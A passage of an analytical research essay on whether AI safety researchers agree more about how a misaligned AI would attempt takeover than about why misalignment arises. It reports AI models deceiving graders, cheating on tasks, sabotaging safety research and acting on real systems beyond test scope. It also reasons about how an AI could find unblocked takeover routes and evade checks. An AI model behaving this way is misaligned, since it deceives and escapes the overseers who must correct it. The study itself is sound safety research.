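Thorstad's criticism mostly concerns whether an AI would attempt a takeover. Control researchers assume that it would, so they can accept much of the criticism. An AI trying to gain power that humans can't take back has to stop them from taking it back, whatever else it cares about. The bank example is still something of a problem for control researchers, because an AI that wanted power but also cared about human welfare might refuse to use some of the available means. Its motives would then affect how it attempted a takeover, though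 not what it basically needed to do.

### Two lists of abilities

Recent reviews of the field show some agreement about what a takeover would require. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven relevant capabilities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) lists eight properties drawn from several writers' published threat models.

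| Property | International report | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Acting and planning independently | Yes | Yes |
| Deception | Yes | Yes |
| Situational awareness (knowing about itself and its circumstances) | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes |
| Copying itself without help | Yes | Yes |
| Inferring what people think | Yes | No |
| Evading oversight | Yes | No |
| Resisting shutdown | No | Yes |
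| Exploiting flaws in training rewards | No | Yes |
| Pursuing an unintended goal in new situations | No | Yes |

The five properties that appear on both lists are all mainly abilities. The three that appear only on Uuk and colleagues' list have more to do with what an AI wants or how it came to want it. Harris would predict this pattern, although the international report does discuss the causes of misalignment elsewhere.

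However, the two lists aren't independent evidence, because Uuk and colleagues used the International AI Safety Report series to find studies. They also looked specifically for threat models about power-seeking AIs, so they were bound to find some common ground. According to the 2026 edition of the report, experts still disagree about exactly which combination of capabilities an AI would need, and at what level.

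Researchers agree even less about whether AIs already have these properties. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies on whether each measured the right thing, covered all of it and would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence exists but has serious limitations. The rating is not an estimate of how likely loss of control is.

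Six of the eight properties received the same rating. The two available studies on self-replication had opposite results. On balance, the evidence was against situational awareness, although the international report had said in February that leading models were starting to show it reliably. This conflict may come partly from the choice of studies, since Uuk and colleagues covered only models released up to mid-2025. Their rating for situational awareness was also the most sensitive to the scoring method, and a more generous method could have changed it to "weakly plausible".

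If everyone accepts that an AI would need to deceive its overseers to take over, control researchers can test each new model for that ability without first settling the disagreement over whether last year's models had it.

### The early story and the late story

Researchers agree less about how an AI would try to take over. In the early story told at *ControlConf 2026*, an AI hacks its data centre or sabotages its successor before superintelligence exists, and in the late story people have to contain a superintelligence.

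Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project made a version of the early case. He said that early systems couldn't take over the world directly, but that the data centres they run in would give them a lot of influence.

Suppose the company with the research agent has money for one more safety project. Someone who worries about the early story might want to protect the training of the next model, because the company knows what it has to protect and where it is, and people may still be able to outwit the AI that threatens it. Someone who worries about the late story might doubt that any such protection would hold, and prefer to work on stopping the company from building a superintelligence too soon. They could choose different projects even if both think each story is possible.

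Speakers at the conference also described takeover attempts that fit neither story well. Copies of an AI might seek power without coordinating, or values might spread from one copy to another. Fitness-seekers, which mostly care about scoring well on the current task, might attempt a takeover only once they were capable enough. *ControlConf 2026* reports that several speakers discussed threats the field had given too little weight, which suggests that any earlier consensus had gaps.

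People who expect a takeover also disagree about which AI would attempt it. Belrose told McLean that it would probably be a military system, because such a system would have access to weapons from the start. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, imagined a thousand cheap copies of an AI about as capable as himself. Richard Ngo said in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that a misaligned AI poses very different threats depending on whether it is on a lone server, inside an AI company or throughout a major military.

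But Ngo mainly argued that who starts a power grab matters less than people think. Once AIs can act independently, an AI that seizes power for itself and one that does so on a person's orders may behave almost identically after the first step. He proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for any group of humans and AIs that tries to take power illegitimately, whoever leads it. If he is right, Turner's belief that a human would give the order needn't lead to different safeguards from the usual belief that the AI would act alone.

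### The routes in a company's risk report

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for its model Claude Opus 4.6 lists eight pathways to a catastrophe, which gives outsiders something definite to criticise. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* summarises them in four broad groups: undermining safety research, tampering with code or with future models, operating outside the company's control, and influencing other AI developers or governments.

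Much of this resembles the early story. Most of the pathways begin with the AI's work inside the company, and several would cause harm only later, through another model or organisation. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", although it found several of the supporting claims weak.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, again discusses specific pathways. There are eight, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanation of the report on LessWrong. A list that stays much the same length for half a year suggests a fairly stable view inside one company, but it is little evidence about the field as a whole. METR's second review provides little independent confirmation either. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's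 Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's own report.

In a discussion under *I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, Harris and a commenter quickly agreed on which scenario they were discussing but still disagreed about whether work on it would succeed. The commenter thought the situation would become much more dangerous once AIs could run copies of themselves inside a company without its knowledge, and that preventing this seemed fairly tractable. Harris welcomed the example as something concrete to think about, but asked why it should be easier to prevent than anything else. The commenter replied that it wasn't particularly easier, and that control methods were just powerful in general.

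### What happened in 2026

By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had reported three incidents in which Claude models acted against real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in all four, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected the model to the real internet.

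The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In all these tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in its general releases.

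These incidents resemble the expected picture in one important respect, since AI agents did unauthorised things to real systems, but the apparent motives were quite different. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames weak operational security, motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. That explanation involves no long-term plan or attempt to gain lasting power. The misbehaviour OpenAI had found in its coding agents by May wasn't scheming either.

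Control researchers could take some encouragement from this. Asking only whether an agent could reach systems it shouldn't would have been useful, even for someone with the wrong idea of why it might do so. But none of the incidents appears to have been a takeover attempt, so they can't show whether researchers are right about what one would look like. A patient schemer would also have had good reason to avoid causing an incident.

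These incidents show how easily a search can miss things. Anthropic found the first three by examining about 141,000 test transcripts, but the search had overlooked a batch that contained the fourth. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious. Anthropic already knew what kind of event it was looking for, and nobody was trying to hide it.

### The route that nobody listed

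Researchers have the least reason to agree about tactics, because a schemer's tactics might be very unlike a red team's, as Harris warns in *I think alignment work is more promising than control work*. Harris's case for a narrow control window even depends on the AI being inventive. The claim that researchers agree about takeover attempts is therefore much more plausible for needs and routes than for tactics.

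Even a small gap in the list of routes can matter a lot. Suppose there are ten ways for an AI to take over, and a company has completely blocked nine of them but doesn't know about the tenth. If the AI picked a route at random and had only one try, the company would be safe 90% of the time. But a capable AI would look for the open route before trying one, so the company's safety would depend on how many routes the AI could examine before anyone noticed.

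| Routes the AI can examine unnoticed | Chance that it finds the open one | Chance that the company is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

The same list protects very well against an AI that blunders into trouble, but hardly at all against one that can explore freely. The company can therefore make itself safer without discovering the tenth route, by making it harder for the AI to explore the other nine unnoticed.

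Agreement between researchers can make it harder to find the routes they have overlooked. Suppose there are ten routes to takeover and two teams each list nine. If each team overlooked one at random, there is a 90% chance that they overlooked different ones and that their combined lists cover all ten. But if both teams learned about takeover from the same papers and conferences, they may well have overlooked the same route, in which case the second list would add nothing.

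Agreement about what the AI would need is safer in this respect. If every route, including the unknown one, requires the AI to run copies of itself without permission, a reliable check for such copies protects against all ten, even if the company doesn't know what the AI would do with them. This works only if the unknown route shares the requirement, but a requirement that follows from the nature of a takeover is less likely to have exceptions than a list of known methods.

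Anthropic makes some allowance for routes it hasn't thought of. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August report divides the expected harm from misalignment into harm through the eight pathways and harm through any others. The report separately argues that its "threat modeling is sufficient", which is hard to show because it requires estimating how much danger lies in possibilities nobody has described.

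The main reply to Harris was to rerun the tests on the actual AI at crunch time. In the ten-route example, this would help if the AI itself played the attacker, because it might find the tenth route and reveal it to the company. But an AI that really wanted to take over would have strong reason to hide that route.

Harris thinks experiments in both fields are largely an excuse to reason in more detail about what it would be sensible to do. On that view, a red team's success rate is less valuable than the new routes it thinks of while working. A team could therefore do useful research even if its final list of routes was incomplete, provided nobody treated a good score against that list as proof of safety.

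### A survey that would settle it

The 2020 survey covered what kind of catastrophe researchers expected, and McLean asked how one might happen and how to prevent it. Neither study included a standard question about why an AI would become misaligned, so their results can't show whether Harris is right that researchers agree more about takeover attempts than about the causes of misalignment.

A better survey would ask the same people both questions. It would first ask them to suppose that an early transformative AI is misaligned and to say what most likely caused the misalignment. It would then ask them to suppose that the AI attempts a takeover and to describe what it would need, which route it would take and what its first steps would be. The respondents should include alignment researchers, security professionals and sceptics as well as control researchers, since control researchers might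 agree with each other simply because they have read the same work.

A survey comparing agreement about takeover attempts with agreement about the causes of misalignment would need a similar level of detail for both. Agreement could be measured as the chance that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer. If respondents divide evenly among four causes of misalignment, that chance is 25%. Merging the causes into two pairs would raise it to 50% without anyone changing their mind. A survey that offered two takeover stories and seven causes of misalignment would therefore be biased towards Harris's claim. Researchers could avoid this by letting respondents answer in their own words, then having people who don't know the survey's purpose sort the answers into equally broad groups.

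The survey should also test the next step of Harris's argument, that agreement about takeover attempts leads to agreement about which work is useful. Respondents could read short, anonymous proposals for control and alignment projects and rate how much each would reduce the risk. If they agreed much more closely about the control projects than about the alignment projects, Harris would have direct evidence that control researchers can more easily agree on what to do. If the ratings varied as widely for control as for alignment, that would suggest that agreeing on what a takeover would look like does little to help researchers choose projects.

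## How far researchers disagree about why AI systems become misaligned

Harris's other factual premise is that researchers have little consensus about why an AI would become misaligned. The company's research agent can illustrate all six of the main explanations. Suppose the company discovers that the agent has been reporting results from experiments it never ran.

### Six explanations for a false report

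If the cause is specification gaming, training taught the agent to do this, because graders gave high marks to reports that looked complete and some of those reports were false. The agent should then misbehave wherever the feedback was wrong, and the remedy is better feedback. Google DeepMind's safety team counts feedback as good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. A reader objected that no real grader could meet this standard, because graders see only evidence of what an AI did, and an AI can fake that evidence.

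In goal misgeneralization, the feedback was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin and it learned to run to the right instead. The company's agent may similarly have learned to hand in full reports rather than honest ones, because it always had time to run its experiments during training, so its full reports were also honest. This account predicts trouble in situations that training didn't cover. The remedy is to train the agent in situations where the two goals conflict.

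A schemer would have invented the results to serve a long-term goal. *Threat Model Literature Review*, published by DeepMind's safety team in 2022, summarises how Ajeya Cotra thought scheming could arise. A company trains a model called Alex on human ratings until it can plan creatively and understands its own training. Alex can then score higher by deceiving its raters than by being honest. It cooperates while people are in control, and seeks power when their control weakens. Such an agent would be unlikely to hand in an obviously false report. Cotra doubted that better ratings would help much. She thought it might help more to use interpretability to select for good motives, or to judge how a model works instead of what it produces.

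Another account is that language models learn to imitate many characters, including villains, from the text they are trained on. Later training brings out one of these characters, normally a helpful assistant. If some training examples look like the work of a dishonest character, the model may adopt that character everywhere, and would then probably be dishonest in other ways too. Developers could remove stories about malicious AIs from the text, or check what each training example implies about the character who would write it.

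Harris added an account based on long tasks in *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed* (May 2026). A model that only learns to predict text has no reason to gather power, because its training takes no account of what its words go on to cause. Reinforcement learning does take account of consequences. It strengthens an action according to its return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

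return at step t = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a discount factor below 1. Suppose the agent spends its first step acquiring extra computing power, which earns no reward, and then finishes on the third step with a reward of 10 instead of 6. If γ is 0.9, the first step has a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Without the extra computing power, the return would have been 0.81 × 6, or about 4.9. Training therefore encourages the agent to acquire computing power first. In a task with only one step, the agent would gain nothing from this.

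Harris expects this kind of planning to increase as developers devote a larger share of their computing power to reinforcement learning and use longer tasks that require more general problem-solving. The character learned from text should limit this planning for a while. Harris suggests that the leading company could give up some of its lead to build AIs that plan less, then use those AIs' alignment research to make the more dangerous kind safer.

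Alex Mallen proposed the sixth explanation in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026). A fitness-seeker invents results because it expects the report to score well. Some fitness-seekers want a high reward on the current task, while others want the company to keep using them. Mallen thinks training might favour fitness-seekers over schemers, because a schemer has to remember that it wants a high score only to serve a later goal. Remembering this never improves its score, so the thought may fade during training.

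Many fitness-seekers would probably cheat noticeably at first, because they care little about what happens after the task. One possible remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that it may cheat. A model that cheats is then still following instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to defy its developers.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization describe how training goes wrong, while schemers and fitness-seekers are possible outcomes. Poor feedback could produce a schemer, a fitness-seeker, or just an agent with a rote habit of making up results, which Mallen doesn't count as fitness-seeking. Two researchers may therefore seem to disagree when one is describing a cause and the other an outcome.

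### Narrow lessons that spread

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) emphasizes Betley and colleagues' control experiment, in which most of the broad misalignment disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

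The code was equally insecure in both cases, so it alone can't explain the difference. Specification gaming explains why a model would go on writing insecure code, but not why it would also misbehave elsewhere. The character account explains both results, because someone who secretly gives a user insecure code is probably malicious, while someone who writes it for a security course is probably a teacher.

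The 2026 study tested this account by changing a model's internal activity. The researchers identified a pattern in that activity that existed before the narrow training and was common to four unrelated kinds of harmful data. Narrow training normally produced broad misalignment at a rate of 27.7%. Removing the pattern throughout training reduced the rate to zero, and adding it to a model that had never had the narrow training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

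Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in four openly available models. By strengthening individual internal features, they made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Those stories are a plausible source of the character, but showing that they are necessary would require testing a model trained without them.

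*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports signs that the narrow training draws on something already present in the model. A model's internal response to a question before the training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

Training data can misalign a model without looking harmful. The AI researcher Owain Evans gave an example in a mid-2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. After training on innocuous personal preferences, such as a favourite soup or composer, a model inferred that they were Adolf Hitler's and began to identify as him. According to Qureshi, the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. A grader checking the answers one by one would have found nothing to correct, so this looks much more like goal misgeneralization than specification gaming, with the model adopting a character it had learned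 from text.

These experiments show that a model can appear to be hiding something when it has no plan. They don't rule out scheming, because models that misbehave openly reveal little about whether a more capable model would hide its aims. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on three ways of reducing emergent misalignment: mixing in good data, adding harmless training afterwards and inoculation prompting. Each made models look better on general tests, but the models were still misaligned when a prompt resembled their original training.

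The character account may also apply less well to future systems. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can select a helpful and harmless character fairly easily, but argues that characters explain only part of how AIs behave now and will behave later. Harris's account of long tasks also suggests this.

### What models learn when cheating pays

Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Specification gaming explains the initial cheating, because the training environment rewarded it by mistake. The other misbehaviour could have come from a bad character or from a new interest in pleasing graders. Højmark and colleagues favour the second explanation, and say that inoculation prompting can partly prevent cheating from spreading into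 other misbehaviour.

Their own study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure how much a model acts to please its grader. Such a model is hard to distinguish from one that aims to do what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on different sets of false documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

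The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Across 14 other coding tests, o3 also tended to side with the grader more as training went on. Its response to documents about other authorities changed comparatively little, so it doesn't seem to have simply become more gullible.

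Another model, gpt-oss-120b, normally shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points towards whatever the documents said the grader wanted. A version trained to cheat shifted by 86 points.

This is good evidence for something like fitness-seeking. But a schemer would also try to please its grader, and Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. The results fit one part of Harris's account, since more reinforcement learning changed what the model responded to, but they don't show planning beyond the current task.

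Even a model that cares about its grader may do so only in some settings. *RL creates split personas* contrasts a single character who works out what each grader wants with several characters who appear in different situations. Its discussion describes a model that took harmful or deceptive actions for a high score but appeared aligned when nothing suggested grading. The model showed no sign of wanting anything beyond the current task. If models often divide in this way, testing an agent in ordinary conversation could tell developers very little about how it behaves when it works on tasks.

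Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether a good character can withstand training that rewards bad behaviour. They taught a small model, gpt-oss-20b, a written constitution that included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking those rules.

In one experiment, researchers rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Without the constitution training, its rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. Models that had learned the constitution reached only 60% by then, but by step 120 their rate was roughly as high as that of the model without the training. When researchers kept rewarding models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate was 65% at step 120.

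The models with the constitution were also more likely to reason that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv was "just a small weapon". They did this before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Anthropic had partly blamed motivated reasoning for its cybersecurity incidents in 2026, and Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training which conflicts with a model's character may have contributed to such cases.

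In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for cheating on coding tasks. The ordinary model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of test problems that it could pass only by cheating. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat, but they cheated less than the ordinary model on written tasks unlike those in training. Explaining the reasons for the rules made little difference in either experiment.

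This counts against relying on a good character to make up for bad feedback. It is weaker evidence against Harris's claim that such a character restrains power-seeking. Harris assumed that an AI would rarely lose much reward by being virtuous, but Khursheed and colleagues deliberately set up their experiments so that it would. The model was also small, and the first experiment rewarded harmful answers rather than gaining power.

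No single account explains all these results. Ryan Greenblatt's description of current models in Redwood Research's April 2026 post also combines several tendencies: he thinks they generally try to appear successful and have various narrower bad habits. One AI company employee replied with a more favourable view, and Redwood Research's discussion was partly about whether the models actively think about the training process and how to score well in it.

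### More agreement than the arguments suggest

DeepMind's safety team reviewed researchers' threat models in 2022 and concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest. The review is relevant to Harris's claim because the team wanted to generate better research projects and choose between them. The team criticised Joe Carlsmith's threat model for not explaining how dangerous AIs would arise, because this made it hard to find concrete research questions.

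The review sorted threat models by the technical cause of misalignment and the path from there to catastrophe. Five of them, by Carlsmith, Paul Christiano, Cotra, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, combined specification gaming with goal misgeneralization and ended with a misaligned AI seeking power. The team then asked its own members how misaligned AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe, if it did cause one. They settled on the same combination, in a version closest to Cotra's.

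That is real agreement, but the categories are broad. Christiano's AIs learn to seek influence because it helps them score well, while Ngo's pick up several good and bad goals that training rewarded in many settings. Researchers might try to prevent the first by looking for signs of influence-seeking during training, and the second by changing the mix of training tasks. The team also noted that each of the five stories would still work without one of its two causes. It found as much agreement about the causes as about the route to catastrophe, so the review doesn't support Harris's claim that researchers agree more about takeover attempts.

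John Wentworth disagreed with the shared threat model and was surprised that people considered a power-seeking AI that deliberately deceives its operators the most likely failure. He argued that training an AI on human ratings already rewards it for deceiving the raters, so it could learn to deceive without any long-term plan. He compared this to the way people often deceive others by first deceiving themselves. If businesses then handed much of the economy to AIs with such habits, disaster could follow even if no AI had planned it. Wentworth thought this story more probable because it needed fewer assumptions.

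Shah, who co-wrote the review, replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which doesn't help anyone find a solution. He thought a good threat model should cover much of the probability of catastrophe and suggest a way to attack the problem. If an AI deceives people deliberately, in some sense it knows that its developers wouldn't approve, and researchers can try to extract that knowledge. Shah guessed that misalignment catastrophes with explicit deception were 20 times as likely as those without it, which would make them about 95% of the total.

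Wentworth doubted that researchers would find explicit thoughts about deception in an AI that had merely learned ways of thinking that mislead people. But Shah expected that they could find the point where the AI computed some reason to prefer the deceptive action. So their disagreement about the cause affected what each would tell an interpretability researcher to look for.

One of the review's authors later reaffirmed the shared threat model and still used it in talks, but was uncertain whether language models would become goal-directed enough for deceptive alignment. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah said misalignment was plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but he had seen no convincing argument for expecting a catastrophe by default. He said developers might accidentally reward deception, but would do reinforcement learning over a week or a month at most, so he would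 expect an AI to learn to grab reward within that period rather than to take over the world.

This is consistent with his odds of 20 to 1, which compare two kinds of catastrophe without measuring how likely either is. But he disagrees with people who expect scheming by default. Harris's premise that researchers disagree therefore seems right about details and probabilities, but it seems to overstate the disagreement about basic mechanisms. Most of these researchers accept that bad feedback and poor generalisation can both cause misalignment, but they disagree about what sort of AI would result.

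### What better feedback would do

The disagreement matters when it changes what a project would achieve. Suppose the company hires experts to grade the agent's reports, and the experts notice many false results that the old graders missed. The company then uses the experts' grades in training.

| Why the agent misbehaves | Effect on its behaviour | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Helps, because the agent stops learning from the old graders' mistakes | Little, apart from leaving fewer faults to find |
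| Goal misgeneralization | Nothing, unless the experts also grade new kinds of situation | Nothing |
| Scheming | Little, once the agent is already scheming | Harder, because it learns what experts notice |
| A harmful character | Helps if the rewarded reports suggest an honest character | May be harder, if the character now appears only in certain settings |
| Planning learned from long tasks | Little, because gathering power still pays | Harder, if the agent learns to gather power less openly |
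| Fitness-seeking | Better work wherever the agent expects a check | Harder, because it cheats less visibly for the same reasons |

The table describes the most likely effect of the new marks if the company changes nothing else. Better marks from the beginning might prevent some schemers or fitness-seekers from developing.

Fitness-seeking is the most awkward case, because better feedback has both a benefit and a drawback. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), Mallen recommends better reward signals for safety research, where poor work could be disastrous. Better signals wouldn't make the AI aligned, but they would get it to pursue something closer to what people want. The AI might even respond quickly, since it only has to learn what the new graders reward.

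Suppose the agent cheats on 100 of its 1,000 tasks. The company's ordinary check would catch 70 of those cheats, the experts would catch 20 others, and neither would catch the remaining 10. Assume training removes exactly the kinds of cheating that graders catch.

| Checks used in training | Cheats that remain | Cheats the company can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check only | 30 | 20, if the experts review the work |
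| Both checks | 10 | 0 |

Training with both checks gives the company a better agent, but neither check can now find anything wrong with it. If specification gaming had produced 100 unrelated bad habits, the training would have removed 90 of them and left only 10 minor problems, so a researcher who believes this explanation would use both checks in training. If the agent instead cheats whenever it expects to get away with it, the training has left that motive intact and removed the company's last evidence of it, so a researcher who believes this explanation would keep the experts' check for testing.

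Mallen worries that if developers repeatedly train away whatever misbehaviour they notice, they will first remove the AIs that cheat openly, and those that remain may be more patient. These could be schemers, or fitness-seekers that avoid suspicion because they want to stay in use. Developers could avoid this by not training against their best tests, but then they would keep finding misalignment while their competitors released models that looked fine.

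Changing views about causes have already reversed one recommendation. Shah told 80,000 Hours that two or three years earlier, people had favoured adding more alignment research to models' training text so that AIs could help with it better. Opinion has since moved towards removing such text, because a model might learn from it to play a malicious AI, or a misaligned model might learn about the safeguards it would face. A team that had spent those years collecting alignment papers for training would have been working against the current recommendation.

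### Work that helps under several accounts

Filtering the training text could help prevent both a harmful character and scheming, for the reasons Shah gives. But it does nothing about bad feedback and may leave the model less able to help with alignment research.

Keeping some good checks out of training also helps under most accounts of misalignment. These checks can reveal cheating that training rewarded by mistake, failures in unfamiliar situations, and fitness-seeking that has become more careful, but a schemer might still pass them all.

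Inoculation prompting has broad appeal because it changes what cheating implies about the model without requiring anyone to find every flaw in the feedback. It could therefore help against specification gaming, a harmful character and fitness-seeking. But Dubiński and colleagues found that it could hide emergent misalignment from general tests. Redwood Research says it might also encourage scheming, because it shows the model throughout training how to score well while protecting its existing goals. Mallen suggests adding a smaller amount of training without the special instruction, using the best oversight available, so that developers don't depend entirely on how the model generalises.

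Motives might also change after training. Mallen describes a fitness-seeker that receives an unusually ambitious task, starts to pursue a long-term goal, and passes that goal to other copies of itself through shared memory. Checking for misalignment both before and throughout deployment would help with this and with any flaw that appears only in new situations.

These projects weaken the link between Harris's first two steps, because researchers who disagree about why AIs become misaligned can still choose work that several of them would consider useful. But a project's benefits vary a great deal between accounts of misalignment, so researchers could disagree about which project to fund first.

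### Disagreements about what to align

Some apparent disagreements about causes are really about goals. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three aims that people call alignment. Task reliability means that an AI does what its developers or users want. Social judiciousness means that an AI, in the setting where people use it, doesn't create or worsen harmful social trends. Takeover avoidance means that a highly capable AI doesn't pursue harmful outcomes in the world.

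A system that recommends videos could be aligned with its designers' intention to get people to click more, but misaligned with its users' interests because it makes them addicted. Researchers could agree completely about how training produced this behaviour and still disagree about whether alignment research should deal with it.

The three aims can also conflict. Someone worried about misinformation may want language models to make fewer false statements, but someone worried about takeover may object if the same work helps models better understand their situation, which a schemer could use against its overseers. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects, including data filtering and evaluation by outside organisations, serve several aims. But they point out that outside evaluators still have to decide whether to test for demographic bias or for an AI's ability to copy itself.

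If better feedback from the company's experts teaches the agent to write accurate reports, the agent becomes more reliable at its task under almost any account of misalignment. Whether it also becomes less likely to attempt a takeover depends on why it was misreporting results. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same improvement counts as progress, either because they have different goals or because they hold different theories of misalignment.

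The two kinds of dispute aren't completely separate. Jha and colleagues argue that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put another aim first must find takeover implausible. That seems too strong, since someone could think takeover possible and still consider present harms more urgent or easier to reduce. But they are right that part of the dispute is about facts. The relevant comparison for Harris's argument is between researchers who share the aim of avoiding takeover, because counting everyone who works on something called alignment would make the field look more confused about causes than it is.

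### Observations that would separate the accounts

When an agent invents results, researchers can distinguish specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by checking its training records. If graders often gave high marks to invented results, the likely cause is poor feedback (specification gaming). If graders consistently marked them down and the agent invents results only in unfamiliar kinds of work, it probably learned the wrong goal from good feedback (goal misgeneralization).

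To test the character account, researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text without stories about villains or malicious AIs, then train both to write insecure code. If the account is right, the second model should show much less broad misalignment. If both became equally misaligned, the stories that Vetter and colleagues found would probably not be the main source of the misalignment.

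Researchers could test Harris's account by giving two copies of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning, with similar feedback, and varying only how long each task lasts. Harris would expect the copy trained on longer tasks to gather more resources and plan further ahead, including on unrelated work. Shah's view suggests that both copies would mainly look for ways to score well before the current task ended. The experiment would be most informative if it included opportunities whose benefits come only after the task ends.

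Mallen proposes what Redwood Research calls an "honest test" for fitness-seekers. An AI company offers the agent real control over its own training in an isolated setting and truthfully explains the situation. An agent that wants only a high reward on the current task should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the company may then stop using it. An agent that wants to stay in use should decline.

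The test works only if the agent believes the offer, and training against the results could teach it not to believe such offers. Refusal is also ambiguous, because an aligned agent and a schemer would both refuse. Højmark and colleagues' method can't tell a schemer from a fitness-seeker. To do that, researchers would have to learn what the agent does when it believes no grader will ever affect it again, or find evidence of a long-term goal inside the model.
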